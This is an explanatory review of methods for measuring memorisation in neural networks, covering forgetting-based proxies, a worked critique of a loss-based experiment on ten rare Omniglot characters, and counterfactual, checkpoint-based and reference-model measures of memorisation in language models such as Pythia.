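| Epoch from which the answer stays right | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Share of epochs with a right answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average probability on the label | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.94 | 0.87 |
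| Learning and forgetting ranks combined | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Second-split forgetting time is not clearly better on this test than the measures from a single run. But the test involves separating mislabelled images from all the others, most of which are typical. Separating mislabelled images from rare ones is harder, and the evidence on real data is indirect.

In one experiment, Maini and colleagues built 20 broad classes from CIFAR-100, each with five subclasses of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The network took longer to learn images from small subclasses, but how quickly it forgot them depended little on subclass size. That fits the theory, but even the smallest subclass had about 16 images in each half, so the experiment included no singletons. In another experiment, removing the images that a network learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones, which suggests that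 many of the late-learned images were rare and useful. Removing the quickly forgotten images did less harm than random removal, and it raised accuracy when the data contained wrong labels.

The method roughly doubles the compute needed for training, and its results depend on the learning rate for B. The network may forget nothing while learning B if the rate is very low, or forget everything if it is very high.

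A network can also quickly forget examples with correct labels. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, it soon forgot aeroplanes with green backgrounds and horses against the sky, because it had been relying on the background.

Backgrounds affect cumulative loss too. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) studied pictures of land birds and water birds, most of them against a matching background. Networks learned the backgrounds before the birds. Fazla and Hashemi prove in a simplified model that when the background is a strong enough clue, the expected loss early in training is above 0.69 for pictures with the unusual background and below 0.69 for the rest, however easy the bird is to recognise. A common land bird over water can therefore have a high cumulative loss. The network may well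 have memorised that picture, but the high loss doesn't show that the bird is rare.

### What a correlated proxy can miss

Lukasik and colleagues object that a proxy can correlate well with the memorisation score and still behave differently. They calculated the average probability on the correct label for ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-100. Unlike memorisation scores, which cluster near 0 and near 1, the average probability had a single peak, with most images near the high end. They also tested prediction depth, the earliest layer from which the network's provisional answers all agree, and it didn't reproduce the two clusters either.

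Images can still be ranked correctly by memorisation when the distribution has a single peak, which is enough to find the 100 most memorised. Estimating what share of the images a network memorised requires a cut-off, and a distribution with one peak offers no natural place to put it.

Missing the trends with network size is more serious. Between ResNet-20 and ResNet-110, the memorisation score rose for the willow photograph and fell for the lion. If the average probability were a good proxy, it should therefore fall for some images as depth increases, but Lukasik and colleagues did not find this. The reason may be that deeper networks fit nearly everything in fewer epochs, including the labels they have to memorise. The average probability would then rise for both images, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the deeper network memorised both less.

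Cumulative loss could easily have the same weakness, because it is calculated from the same probabilities. It adds up their negative logarithms instead of averaging the probabilities themselves, which gives more weight to epochs when the network is confidently wrong. Ravikumar and colleagues say that cumulative loss captures the two clusters, but the histograms they cite are of learning time. Their histograms of cumulative loss show a long tail rather than a second cluster.

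Their tests on several architectures don't resolve the point about size, since they compare every network with the same published scores. A better test would check whether cumulative loss rises for the willow and falls for the lion from ResNet-20 to ResNet-110. Without such a test, cumulative loss is a reasonable way to choose which images from one run to examine by retraining, but it can't show whether a larger network memorises more.

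## A full test: ten images that each appear once

Zhou and colleagues write that they "directly use the training loss to measure memorization", and they apply this measure to ten images that each occur once in their training data. Their linear model is simple enough to work out the loss on such rare examples by hand, and the paper gives enough numbers to check whether low loss shows memorisation. The networks they describe as memorising did memorise the ten images, but the evidence for this comes from the test losses, not the training losses. At least one of the networks they describe as not memorising had largely memorised the images too.

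### Rare features in the linear model

When a feature occurs in only one sample, its coefficient affects no other prediction, so training sets it to whatever value fits that sample exactly, even if the label is wrong. Suppose a sample's common features contribute 3.0 to its label and its rare feature R has a true coefficient of 2.0, so the label ought to be 5.0. Without the sample, training leaves R's coefficient, $w$, at zero and the model predicts 3.0. The held-out loss is therefore easy to calculate for any label:

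| Case | Label | Learned $w$ | Training loss | Held-out loss | Error on a new sample with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact label | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Noisy label | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 4.84 | 0.2 |
| Decimal point in the wrong place | 52 | 49.0 | 0 | 2,401 | 47.0 |
| R has no real effect, noisy label | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The loss-based memorisation score here equals the held-out loss, $w^2$. Inferring memorisation from zero training loss is therefore correct if the rare feature makes a real difference to the label, but wrong in the last row, where the model had almost nothing to memorise. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the true coefficients fall slowly from 1 for the most common feature to 0.4 for the rarest. Leaving out a sample with a feature of its own would therefore raise the loss on that sample by at least 0.16 on average, so the inference is usually safe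 there.

The exact fit disappears once R occurs twice. If the first sample's label is 5.2 and a second sample has the same common part and a label of 4.9, the best value of $w$ is 2.05. This is closer to the true value of 2.0, but each sample now has a loss of 0.0225.

### Combining rare features

The paper's main theoretical result concerns new samples that combine several rare features, each of which occurred only once in training and never with the others. The expected squared error on such a sample is at most proportional to the noise variance times the number of rare features in it, apart from small terms for the common features and for features that never occurred. The full bound also contains the logarithm of the total number of features, because it must hold for all of them at once. In the revised version of the paper, a feature's share of the error is inversely proportional to how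 often it occurred in training.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, two rare features contribute about 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, ignoring the logarithm and constant factors. The prediction is then off by roughly 0.3.

The result with noise requires features so rare that no training sample contains two of them. If a sample did contain two, R and Q, with true coefficients of 2.0 and 0.2, the model could learn only that the coefficients add up to 2.2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares would set both to 1.1, which fits the sample exactly but is wrong by 0.9 on any new sample that contains just one of the two features. The bound also assumes ordinary random noise, so it doesn't cover the misplaced decimal point. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorising mislabelled examples can make predictions on new combinations worse.

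### Ten characters among 40,003 triplets

In the experiment, each example is a stack of three small pictures, and the network has to predict the sum of their labels. Nearly all the pictures are handwritten digits from MNIST, with 77,435 zeros but only 774 nines.

Zhou and colleagues added pictures of ten different characters from Omniglot, labelled 0 to 9. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes Omniglot as a dataset for learning a concept from one example. It contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, each drawn by 20 people (*Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised*, 2026). After removing one digit to make the total divisible by three, Zhou and colleagues had 40,003 training triplets. Each of the ten characters appears in one triplet, and the chance that any two of them share a triplet is below 0.1%.

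Every test triplet contains two of the ten characters and one new digit from 0 to 4. Combining the 45 possible pairs of characters with the 500 digits gives 22,500 triplets. The character pictures are the same as in training, so the test measures whether a network can use them in new combinations, not whether it can recognise another person's drawing of the same character.

Three of the four networks run ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on each picture separately. Sum adds up the three outputs. Linear passes the features from the three pictures to a single linear layer, and 2-layer passes them to a small two-layer network. Cross-channel runs ResNet-18 once on the whole stack, as if the three pictures were the colour channels of one photograph. Zhou and colleagues trained each network for 300 epochs, without weight decay and with a weight decay of 0.5, and reported the average squared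 error:

| Network | Training loss, no weight decay | Test loss, no weight decay | Training loss, weight decay 0.5 | Test loss, weight decay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0004 | 0.1760 | 0.0245 | 2.8744 |
| Linear | 0.0004 | 0.1662 | 0.0505 | 1.5539 |
| 2-layer | 0.0010 | 0.1351 | 0.0264 | 0.6447 |
| Cross-channel | 0.0023 | 22.9671 | 0.0375 | 23.6506 |

They label the results without weight decay "Memorization" and the results with it "No Memorization". They conclude that the first three networks can handle new combinations because those networks memorised the characters.

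### What the average training loss can hide

The training losses are averages over all 40,003 triplets, and only ten of those contain a character. If the network fitted all the other triplets perfectly, the whole error would fall on these ten. So

$$\text{average loss on the ten} \;\le\; \frac{40{,}003}{10} \times \text{average loss on all triplets}$$

For Sum without weight decay, the total squared error is 40,003 × 0.0004, or about 16. If all of it fell on the ten images, they would average 1.6 each. With weight decay, the total is about 980, or 98 each.

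We can compare these limits with the error of a network that never trained on the characters. The characters' labels have nothing to do with their shapes, so such a network cannot work them out. If it predicts the digits correctly, the best it can do for the characters is to count each one as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, which gives a mean squared error of 8.25.

| Network | Highest possible average loss on the ten, no weight decay | Highest possible average loss on the ten, weight decay 0.5 |
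|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.6 | 98 |
| Linear | 1.6 | 202 |
| 2-layer | 4.0 | 106 |
| Cross-channel | 9.2 | 150 |

Without weight decay, the limits for Sum, Linear and 2-layer are below 8.25, so these networks must have learned something about the ten labels. But a limit of 1.6 doesn't show that the loss on each triplet is near zero, because Sum could have fitted nine exactly and been off by 4 on the tenth. To guarantee an average loss of 0.01 on the ten triplets, the overall average loss would have to be 0.0000025 or lower.

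With weight decay, every limit is far above 8.25. The averages are consistent with both a perfect fit to the ten triplets and no fit at all, so they don't support the label "No Memorization".

Most of the increase in training loss probably comes from ordinary digits. If the Sum network had counted all ten characters as 0, the squared errors would add up to 285, less than a third of the total of 980.

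### What the test losses show

Even a separate loss for each of the ten triplets wouldn't show whether Sum's output for each image is correct. Suppose a triplet contains a character labelled 7 and pictures of a three and a four, so the target is 14. Sum can fit it with outputs of 7, 3 and 4, but outputs of 5, 4 and 5 also add up to 14. If those two pictures occur nowhere else, the rest of the training data won't directly correct their outputs. This is the same problem as with R and Q. The test triplets help because they put each character with different pictures.

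For Sum, we can work backwards from the test loss to the error on the characters. Let $e_i$ be the error in the network's output for character $i$, and assume that its outputs for the new digits are correct. The average squared error over the 45 pairs is then

$$\frac{8\,(e_1^2 + \dots + e_{10}^2) + (e_1 + \dots + e_{10})^2}{45}$$

The second term is zero if the errors cancel out and largest if they are all equal. These two extremes give a range for the mean squared error per character:

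| Outputs for the characters | Test loss | Mean squared error per character | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, no weight decay | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Sum, weight decay 0.5 | 2.87 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Always 4.5 | 14.7 | 8.25 | 2.9 |

Without weight decay, the Sum network's output for a character is typically within about 0.3 of its label. The network could have learned that label only from the one triplet that contains the character. Because the labels are arbitrary, the held-out loss is at least 8.25 on average, so the loss-based score is above 8. This is strong evidence of memorisation that doesn't rely on the training loss.

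With weight decay, the outputs are off by about 1, which is still much better than the 2.9 from guessing. The average score is at least 8.25 − 1.6, or about 6.6. This network memorised the ten labels too, only less precisely. Linear and 2-layer had lower test losses than Sum with weight decay, so they probably memorised the labels as well. (The calculation doesn't carry over exactly, because their last layers can treat the three positions in the stack differently.)

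The comparison is therefore between more and less precise memorisation. For Sum, more precise memorisation unsurprisingly goes with a lower test loss. The network adds its outputs for the separate pictures, so the test loss mostly measures how accurately it learned the ten labels.

A second experiment in the paper's appendix used ten drawings of each character, 100 in all, and put one in each test triplet. For Sum, the test loss was 0.07 without weight decay and 0.83 with it, again far below 8.25. The average training loss of 0.0002 is more informative here, because if the whole error were spread evenly over 100 triplets, each would have a loss of only 0.08. But a good fit is weaker evidence of memorisation than in the main experiment, because a network trained without one drawing might still learn the label from the other nine drawings of the same character.

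### Other effects of weight decay

Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher test losses to reduced memorisation. Weight decay does reduce memorisation in other settings. For example, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* reports a reduction on CIFAR-100, measured with an extra layer. But weight decay shrinks weights throughout a network, so it has other effects too.

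ResNet-18 normally contains batch normalisation. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) explains that weight decay changes the effective learning rate in networks with such layers. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found that weight decay also slows the usual growth during training of sharpness, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. In convolutional networks, which include ResNet-18, they found that it also damps the oscillations that follow.

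Weight decay can even improve performance on new combinations. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to apply two operations in a row. Each of the eight operations was a fixed reshuffling of 16 symbols. The models trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations and were tested on the other 19. Accuracy on the unseen pairs was about 15% without weight decay and about 90% with a moderate amount, but three times that amount reduced it to chance.

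This is the opposite of what happened to the ten characters between no weight decay and a moderate amount. The results may differ because each of Ali's operations occurs in many training examples, so the network doesn't have to learn any of them from a single one. The weight decay strengths in the two studies also aren't directly comparable, since the networks and training methods differ.

Weight decay can also determine which rule a network learns. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), all the one-layer transformers trained with weight decay learned the same rule. Of the 30 trained without it, 18 learned a different rule, which was correct on only about 55% of unfamiliar examples.

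The results for Sum suggest that weight decay hurt predictions for the characters more than for the common digits, since test loss rose by 2.70 while average training loss rose by only 0.024. But the test triplets also contain new digits, and the paper doesn't report the loss of the networks with weight decay on triplets made up only of new digits. Reduced memorisation of the characters would be the likely explanation if that loss barely changed, but if it rose a lot, part of the damage would be unrelated to rare examples.

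### The Cross-channel network

Cross-channel without weight decay has a training loss of 0.0023, low enough for Zhou and colleagues to list it under "Memorization". But its test loss is 22.97, higher than the 16.7 it would get by always answering 11, the average sum of a test triplet.

The average training loss doesn't show that this network fitted the ten triplets, because it is high enough to allow a loss of 9.2 on each. The network probably did fit them, since similar networks can fit tens of thousands of random labels. If so, it memorised them, because nothing else in the training data would have let it predict those sums. But what it learned was apparently tied to the whole stack of three pictures and didn't help when the same character appeared in a different stack.

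Cross-channel also handled new combinations poorly when the training data contained hundreds of examples of a digit. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of nines in the training data from 100 to 550 and tested the networks on triplets with new pictures of nines. The test losses of Sum, Linear and 2-layer were between about 0.5 and 2.25, while they plot Cross-channel's losses on a scale from 10 to 18.

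Cross-channel and Sum both have a low average training loss and probably memorised the ten labels. Only Sum can reuse them, because it processes each picture separately.

### The authors' check on the nines

Zhou and colleagues also estimated loss-based memorisation scores directly, using Feldman and Zhang's method of training on random subsets. They trained 100 networks, each on 80% of the 40,000 triplets in the version of the dataset without Omniglot, and calculated scores for the triplets that contain a nine. The average score was 2.41, with a standard deviation of 7.54 and a maximum of 80.38.

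The nines in this check are much less rare than the ten characters. The full training set contains 774 nines, so a network that trained without one of them still trained on about 600 others. Many of the nines should therefore be predictable, like the heron among the ducks.

The scores fit that expectation. The ten highest add up to 523, out of a total of about 1,865 (774 nines with an average score of 2.41), so about 1% of the nines account for 28% of the measured memorisation. The highest score means that networks trained without that triplet were typically off by about 9, as they would be if they counted the nine as a zero. Only about 20 networks left out any given triplet, so the most extreme scores are probably somewhat too high.

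Zhou and colleagues point out that each of the ten highest-scoring examples appears once in the training set. So does every other nine, because the team repeated pictures only for the digits 0 to 3. The networks' average training loss was also near zero. Neither rarity nor low average loss explains why one nine scores 80 while the average score is 2.41.

They also take the high scores as evidence that including a rare example strongly affects predictions on new combinations. But the score compares losses on the training triplet itself. To measure that effect, they would have to compare the loss on new triplets with and without the rare example in the training data.

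### Measuring the ten losses directly

Zhou and colleagues don't report separate losses for the ten triplets with characters, but they link to their code, and training one network took them about an hour. Running the ten triplets through a trained Sum network would show how well it fits each one. Training another network without those triplets, still with no weight decay, would give their held-out losses. Comparing the two networks' losses on the 22,500 test triplets would also show how much of the original network's success came from the ten characters, because the networks would no longer differ in weight decay.

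## Language models: low loss on text seen once

A language model's loss on a passage is usually an average over its tokens. Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict, unlike the arbitrary labels of Zhou and colleagues' ten characters. After "The committee will publish its findings in due", nearly any model of English gives "course" a high probability, whether or not it trained on that sentence.

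Grammar, stock phrases, common knowledge and templates all make tokens predictable. A passage can also make its own later tokens predictable, because a model can copy a name or phone number that appeared a few lines earlier. Suppose four texts each occur once in the training data, and the trained model has a loss of 0.01 per token on all of them:

| Text | Training loss per token | Held-out loss per token | Difference |
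|---|---|---|---|
| A random identifier of 12 hexadecimal digits | 0.01 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| The word "ha" 200 times in a row | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Standard terms and conditions with a new company's name | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| The second appearance of an email address in a letter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Assuming one token per digit, the identifier's held-out loss is the natural logarithm of 16, the lowest possible average for digits drawn at random from 16 options. The other held-out losses are invented. The model had to memorise the identifier, but it could have predicted nearly all of the other three texts without training on them.

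Copying is the easiest of these causes to remove. In one *TRAP* experiment on personal details in student essays, the prompt for each detail starts just after its last earlier appearance, so the prompt contains no copy of it. Another experiment uses made-up job applicant files that include phone numbers and addresses. The test prompt gives only the applicant's name and application number, because a model given the whole file could copy the answer from it.

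### Counterfactual memorisation

Researchers can't remove grammar and common knowledge from a prompt, so they have to estimate how much these contribute. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues adapted Feldman's score for this purpose in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2023). Their definition, as Tiwari and colleagues restate it, compares how well models predict a text, on average, after training on random subsets of the data that include the text and on random subsets that don't. If the measure is log-probability per token, the score is the difference in the last column of the table.

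These studies have stayed small because they require training so many models. The early results are now mostly of historical interest, but the definition is still the standard researchers use to check measures that require less compute.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, raise another problem, which is that an average over many training runs describes an architecture, while someone worried about a particular model wants to know what that model memorised. Two training runs on the same data in different orders might produce models that memorise different passages.

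Most measures of memorisation in text compare the log-probability that a model gives the text with some reference, as *TRAP* points out. They differ mainly in the choice of reference:

| Measure | Reference for the text's log-probability | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | A fixed number, the same for every text | None |
| Counterfactual memorisation | The average under models trained without the text | Hundreds of models |
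| Difference in differences | Its value before training on the text, corrected for the change on held-out text | None, but it needs saved checkpoints |
| Target and reference | Its value under one model trained on the other half of the data | One model |
| Prior-aware memorisation | The log of the ending's average probability after random beginnings | None |

### Held-out text as a control group

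Difference in differences comes from economics, where researchers use it to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing changes in places that adopted it with changes in places that didn't. Lesci and colleagues apply it to a single training run. Large language models usually train on each text once, so the saved checkpoints include versions of the same model from before and after it trained on a given batch. Here is an invented case:

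| Text | Loss just before training on the batch | Loss at a later checkpoint | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The batch | 2.60 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| Validation text, which the model never trains on | 2.64 | 2.57 | 0.07 |

The model improved by 0.07 on text it never trained on, so only the remaining 0.03 counts as memorisation of the batch. Comparing just the two later losses would give 0.07, because the batch was slightly easier to begin with. In symbols, with $\bar{Y}$ for average log-probability, $g$ for the step that trains on the batch and $c$ for the later checkpoint, the estimate is

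$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big[\bar{Y}_c(\text{batch}) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\text{batch})\big] - \big[\bar{Y}_c(\text{validation}) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\text{validation})\big]$$

The main assumption is that if the model had not trained on the batch, it would have improved as much on the batch as on the validation text. This is weaker than assuming that the batch and the validation text are equally hard.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with published training data and frequent checkpoints. They used eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled 100 sequences for every 1,000 training steps and compared these with 2,000 validation sequences at 96 checkpoints.

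Memorisation immediately after training on a text was strongest early in the run and rose and fell with the learning rate. Much of it then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 further steps. By the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation was no longer statistically significant for many groups of sequences, and it was strongest for the groups seen most recently. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the method detected no lasting memorisation in the smallest.

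These estimates are averages over groups, so they can't show whether the model memorised a particular text. Completely memorising the random identifier, for example, lowers the total loss by about 33. That is 0.016 per token over a sequence of 2,048 tokens, and 0.00016 per token when averaged over 100 sequences, so a model could memorise the occasional password without visibly affecting the estimate.

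### A model trained on the other half

In *TRAP*, the comparison needs one extra model. The researchers split the data into two halves at random and train a model on each, using the same settings. For text in the first half, they subtract the second model's log-probability from the first model's:

$$\mathrm{TRA}(x) = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{t \in J}\big[\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big]$$

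$J$ is the set of tokens being tested, such as the digits of a phone number. This difference, averaged over random splits and training runs, equals the counterfactual memorisation score for models trained on half the data, so one pair of models gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of that score. Near copies can lower the difference, as they do other scores based on random subsets.

One experiment directly tests the premise that a model couldn't have predicted a rare text. Each made-up applicant has a portal number, which a hidden rule calculates from six details in the applicant's file. The rule has five levels of difficulty, from a small lookup table to complicated modular arithmetic, and the files are otherwise identical. At the easiest level, Pythia models learned the rule within a few epochs and had memorised almost none of the numbers at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.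 At the harder levels, they never learned the rule and memorised more of the numbers.

The portal numbers were equally specific to one applicant at every level. What changed was whether a model could work them out.

Models with the same training loss can differ in how much they memorise. On the essays and on a set of medical cases, models trained with a higher learning rate memorised more than others with the same loss. The gap was clearer when the researchers measured memorisation by the probability of the text than when they used the reference model.

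The paper also tests whether a model memorises rare secrets mixed into ordinary data. In 20 of the 2,000 examples, the answer is the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appears nowhere in the file. When training stopped at the lowest validation loss, the model had memorised these numbers far more than a model trained on the 20 examples alone. Those 20 examples contain nothing general to learn, so validation loss for the model trained only on them is lowest after one epoch. In the mixture, training on the other 1,980 examples keeps lowering validation loss for several more epochs, and the model trains on the secrets again in each one. A model can therefore train many times on a text that occurs only once in the data, as is common in fine-tuning.

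### The same ending after other beginnings

Tiwari and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. They split a passage into a beginning $p$ and an ending $s$, and call it memorised if it passes two tests:

$$P(s \mid p) > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The first test requires the model to give the ending a reasonable probability after its own beginning. The second requires this probability to be much higher than $P(s)$, the ending's average probability after other beginnings, estimated from 5,000 random ones. If a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", the passage may fail the second test, since "John Doe" is a common placeholder. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is a difference, with $\log P(s)$ in place of the held-out log-probability.

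A passage ending in "Saginaw Bay" had a ratio of 2.9, and one about members of the "Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358. In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that passed the first test failed the second. Short endings that were names failed most often. In larger models, the share that passed both tests was generally lower, so a high probability was weaker evidence of memorisation.

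Tiwari and colleagues also checked their measure against counterfactual memorisation in a second retraining experiment. They added exact copies of a passage to the training data, along with altered copies that shared only 20% of its tokens. Across 25 passages, both measures rose as exact copies replaced altered ones.

The measure classes calculated answers as memorised, and it can also miss text that a model did memorise. If a model has memorised a slogan so thoroughly that it produces the slogan after unrelated text, $P(s)$ rises and the slogan looks common. The estimate of $P(s)$ is also less certain for long endings. With 5,000 beginnings, the paper's general bound allows a standard error of up to 0.007, while the threshold $m$ for 50-token endings is 0.0001. The real error is probably much smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

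### Templates and membership tests

Reports that a model memorised a text after one exposure are especially likely to be false positives. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on training dynamics, write that in these cases the model is often reconstructing templated text or frequent patterns. They also cite experiments in which models had to see text many times to memorise it word for word.

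If that is right, then $f$, the chance that a model fits an unpredictable text after training on it, is very low for text seen once. Near-zero loss on such a text is then evidence that the text was predictable. For example, if a model trains once on a version of a software licence with a new copyright holder and then completes it perfectly, it has probably trained on thousands of other versions.

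Membership tests, which are meant to determine whether a text was in the training data, are a further check on what low loss can show. The simplest one classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Biderman and colleagues report that membership tests on the Pythia models barely beat random guessing. They give three reasons: the training set is huge, the models pass through it only about once, and so much text outside the set overlaps with text inside it that the boundary is unclear.

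Some texts are easier to predict than others, which makes this worse. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on a licence it never trained on and 2.5 on a short story it did train on. A test that labels every text with a loss below 1.0 as training data gets both wrong. When a test like this performs no better than chance, a low loss is usually weak evidence that the model trained on the text, and even weaker evidence that it memorised it.

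Loss identifies training data much better for the favourite numbers in *TRAP*, where the tests separated training secrets from new ones almost perfectly. The numbers are all random, so they have the same high held-out loss and can fairly be compared with a fixed threshold. The model also trained on each of them several times. The poor results on Pythia therefore show only that differences in difficulty between ordinary passages hide most of the effect of a single exposure, and they don't rule out memorisation of rare text.

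### Text that looks forgotten

A different kind of test gives a model the start of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest. This test can miss text that the model has memorised. Duan, Khona and colleagues (*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, 2025) studied sequences that two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, trained on once. They kept only complex sequences, which a standard compression program could shrink by no more than 20%. They gave the model 32 tokens, let it write the next 64, and counted the minimum number of edits needed to turn its output into the original.

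Some sequences needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not trained on them again. Duan and colleagues call these sequences latent memories. They made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, added a little random noise to the weights of each, and kept the best completion. This recovered many of the latent memories, but not sequences that the model had never completed well or had not yet trained on. Sampling 200 completions at each of four randomness settings from the unaltered model did not recover the latent memories.

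The proposed diagnostic measures the loss on the true text rather than checking what the model writes. The two can disagree because of a single token. Suppose 63 of the 64 tokens have a loss of 0.02, but at the fifth token the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and another token 0.5. The average loss is only about 0.03. But if the model always picks the most likely token, it goes wrong at the fifth and may never return to the original text.

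Latent sequences had much lower losses than the other two groups. The evidence is a histogram with no threshold or error rates, so we can't tell how often a low loss would correctly identify a latent memory.

The low loss might also come from training on reworded versions of the same text. The published examples include a website disclaimer telling readers to verify claims with the manufacturer, and an automatic message directing Spanish speakers to another Ubuntu chat channel. Both look like templates. At one checkpoint the model wrote a differently worded version of the Ubuntu message, which suggests that it had trained on other versions. The search for repeats looked for shared runs of at least 30 tokens, so it could have missed reworded ones.

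The sequences that the model had not yet trained on are a useful but not quite fair control. Duan and colleagues chose the latent sequences because the model completed them well at some later checkpoint, but they don't mention choosing the unseen sequences in the same way. If a model sometimes completes a sequence well without having trained on it, noise might recover that sequence too.

They also found that after the first checkpoint, completions improved about as often as they worsened. This is compatible with the fading that Lesci and colleagues found, because a few sequences could persist throughout training while the average effect over a hundred sequences faded.

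### Recitation and recollection

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compare memorised text that is common in the training data with memorised text that is rare. They call a sequence memorised if a model, given 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. They call a memorised sequence recited if it occurs more than five times in the training data, and recollected if it occurs five times or fewer. Recollected text is therefore rare but can occur more than once.

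They sampled 32 sequences of each kind for each Pythia model, plus 64 that the model could not complete, half of them rare and half common. They then split the change in a sequence's loss at a training step into contributions from each text in the batch, the optimiser's momentum and weight decay. The contribution of text $z$ to the loss on sequence $x$ is

$$-\,\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \; \lVert u(z) \rVert \; \cos\big(\Phi(x), u(z)\big)$$

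$\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the step, and $u(z)$ is the part of the update due to $z$. The cosine measures how closely their directions align. Training on $z$ lowers the loss on $x$ when the cosine is positive and raises it when the cosine is negative.

In Pythia-1B, the cosine between a sequence and its own update settled at 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the rest. Updates from other text tended to raise the loss on recited sequences but had little effect on recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues infer that recited text needs repetition because other training keeps overwriting it, while recollected text survives because other training barely affects it. This could also explain how a latent memory lasts without further exposure. The analysis simulates the updates from saved checkpoints and leaves out momentum,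 so the cosines are approximate.

They also tested whether these quantities help to predict which sequences the final model will complete. At step 10,000, the results were:

| Model | Loss alone | Loss and decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 84.4% (108 of 128 sequences) | 90.6% (116 of 128) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.3% (99 of 128) | 88.3% (113 of 128) |

The decomposition adds eight correct predictions for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. These gains are useful, but with 128 sequences some of the difference may be chance. Loss alone is a weaker early predictor in larger models because they can predict more text without memorising it, so their loss on the other sequences is lower too.

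The test only checks whether a model completes a text, so it doesn't establish whether the model would have done so without training on it. Eichin and colleagues removed repetitive text and most code, which excludes some easy cases, but the two groups may still differ in how predictable they are. The test's results also don't always replicate. When Eichin and colleagues ran the same test on their own equipment, between 10% and 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised failed it, probably because of small numerical differences.

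### Reward models and Memory Dial

Two other papers from 2026 show how important a held-out comparison is. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. These models train on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. The team trained 25 models on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other five. They held out all of a user's pairs together so that a model could not learn that user's preferences from the remaining pairs.

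The models in Verhoeven and colleagues' study fitted most of the pairs but memorised few of them, by the definition used here. The five models that had not trained on a given pair usually still got it right, and few pairs had a high counterfactual score. Verhoeven and colleagues write that the models had "memorized" most of the pairs after training, but they use the word to mean that the models usually got them right.

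The pairs the models did memorise were not the ones people found hard. When a user strongly preferred one answer, models trained on the pair were much more confident in that answer than usual, but models not trained on it were barely more confident. On one dataset, the training objective used the strength of the preference, which may have caused part of this effect. The pattern was similar on the other dataset, where the objective did not use preference strength. People's sense of which examples are easy is therefore a poor guide to what a model could predict without training on them.

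*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) treats lower loss as stronger memorisation. Its method combines the usual loss with a second one that pushes the model to be more confident about its training text, and a setting called α controls the mix. The clearest evidence that α affects memorisation comes from benchmark questions. For each benchmark, Zhang and Emami added 50 questions to the training data and held out 950. As α rose, accuracy on the added questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the held-out questions hardly changed. However, the models trained on the added questions many times, so this isn't evidence about text seen once.

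For ordinary text, Zhang and Emami report the loss on the ends of passages of different frequency:

| Text | Loss at α = 0 | Loss at α = 0.8 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

Frequent text has lower loss at every setting, and they conclude that it is easier to memorise. But frequent text is also easier to predict without memorising it, which would produce the same ordering. They found that loss on text occurring only once also falls as α rises, but this too could reflect better prediction without memorisation. A loss of 29.69 is also far from zero. If it is the total for the ending, as its size suggests, the model gives that ending a probability of about one in eight trillion.

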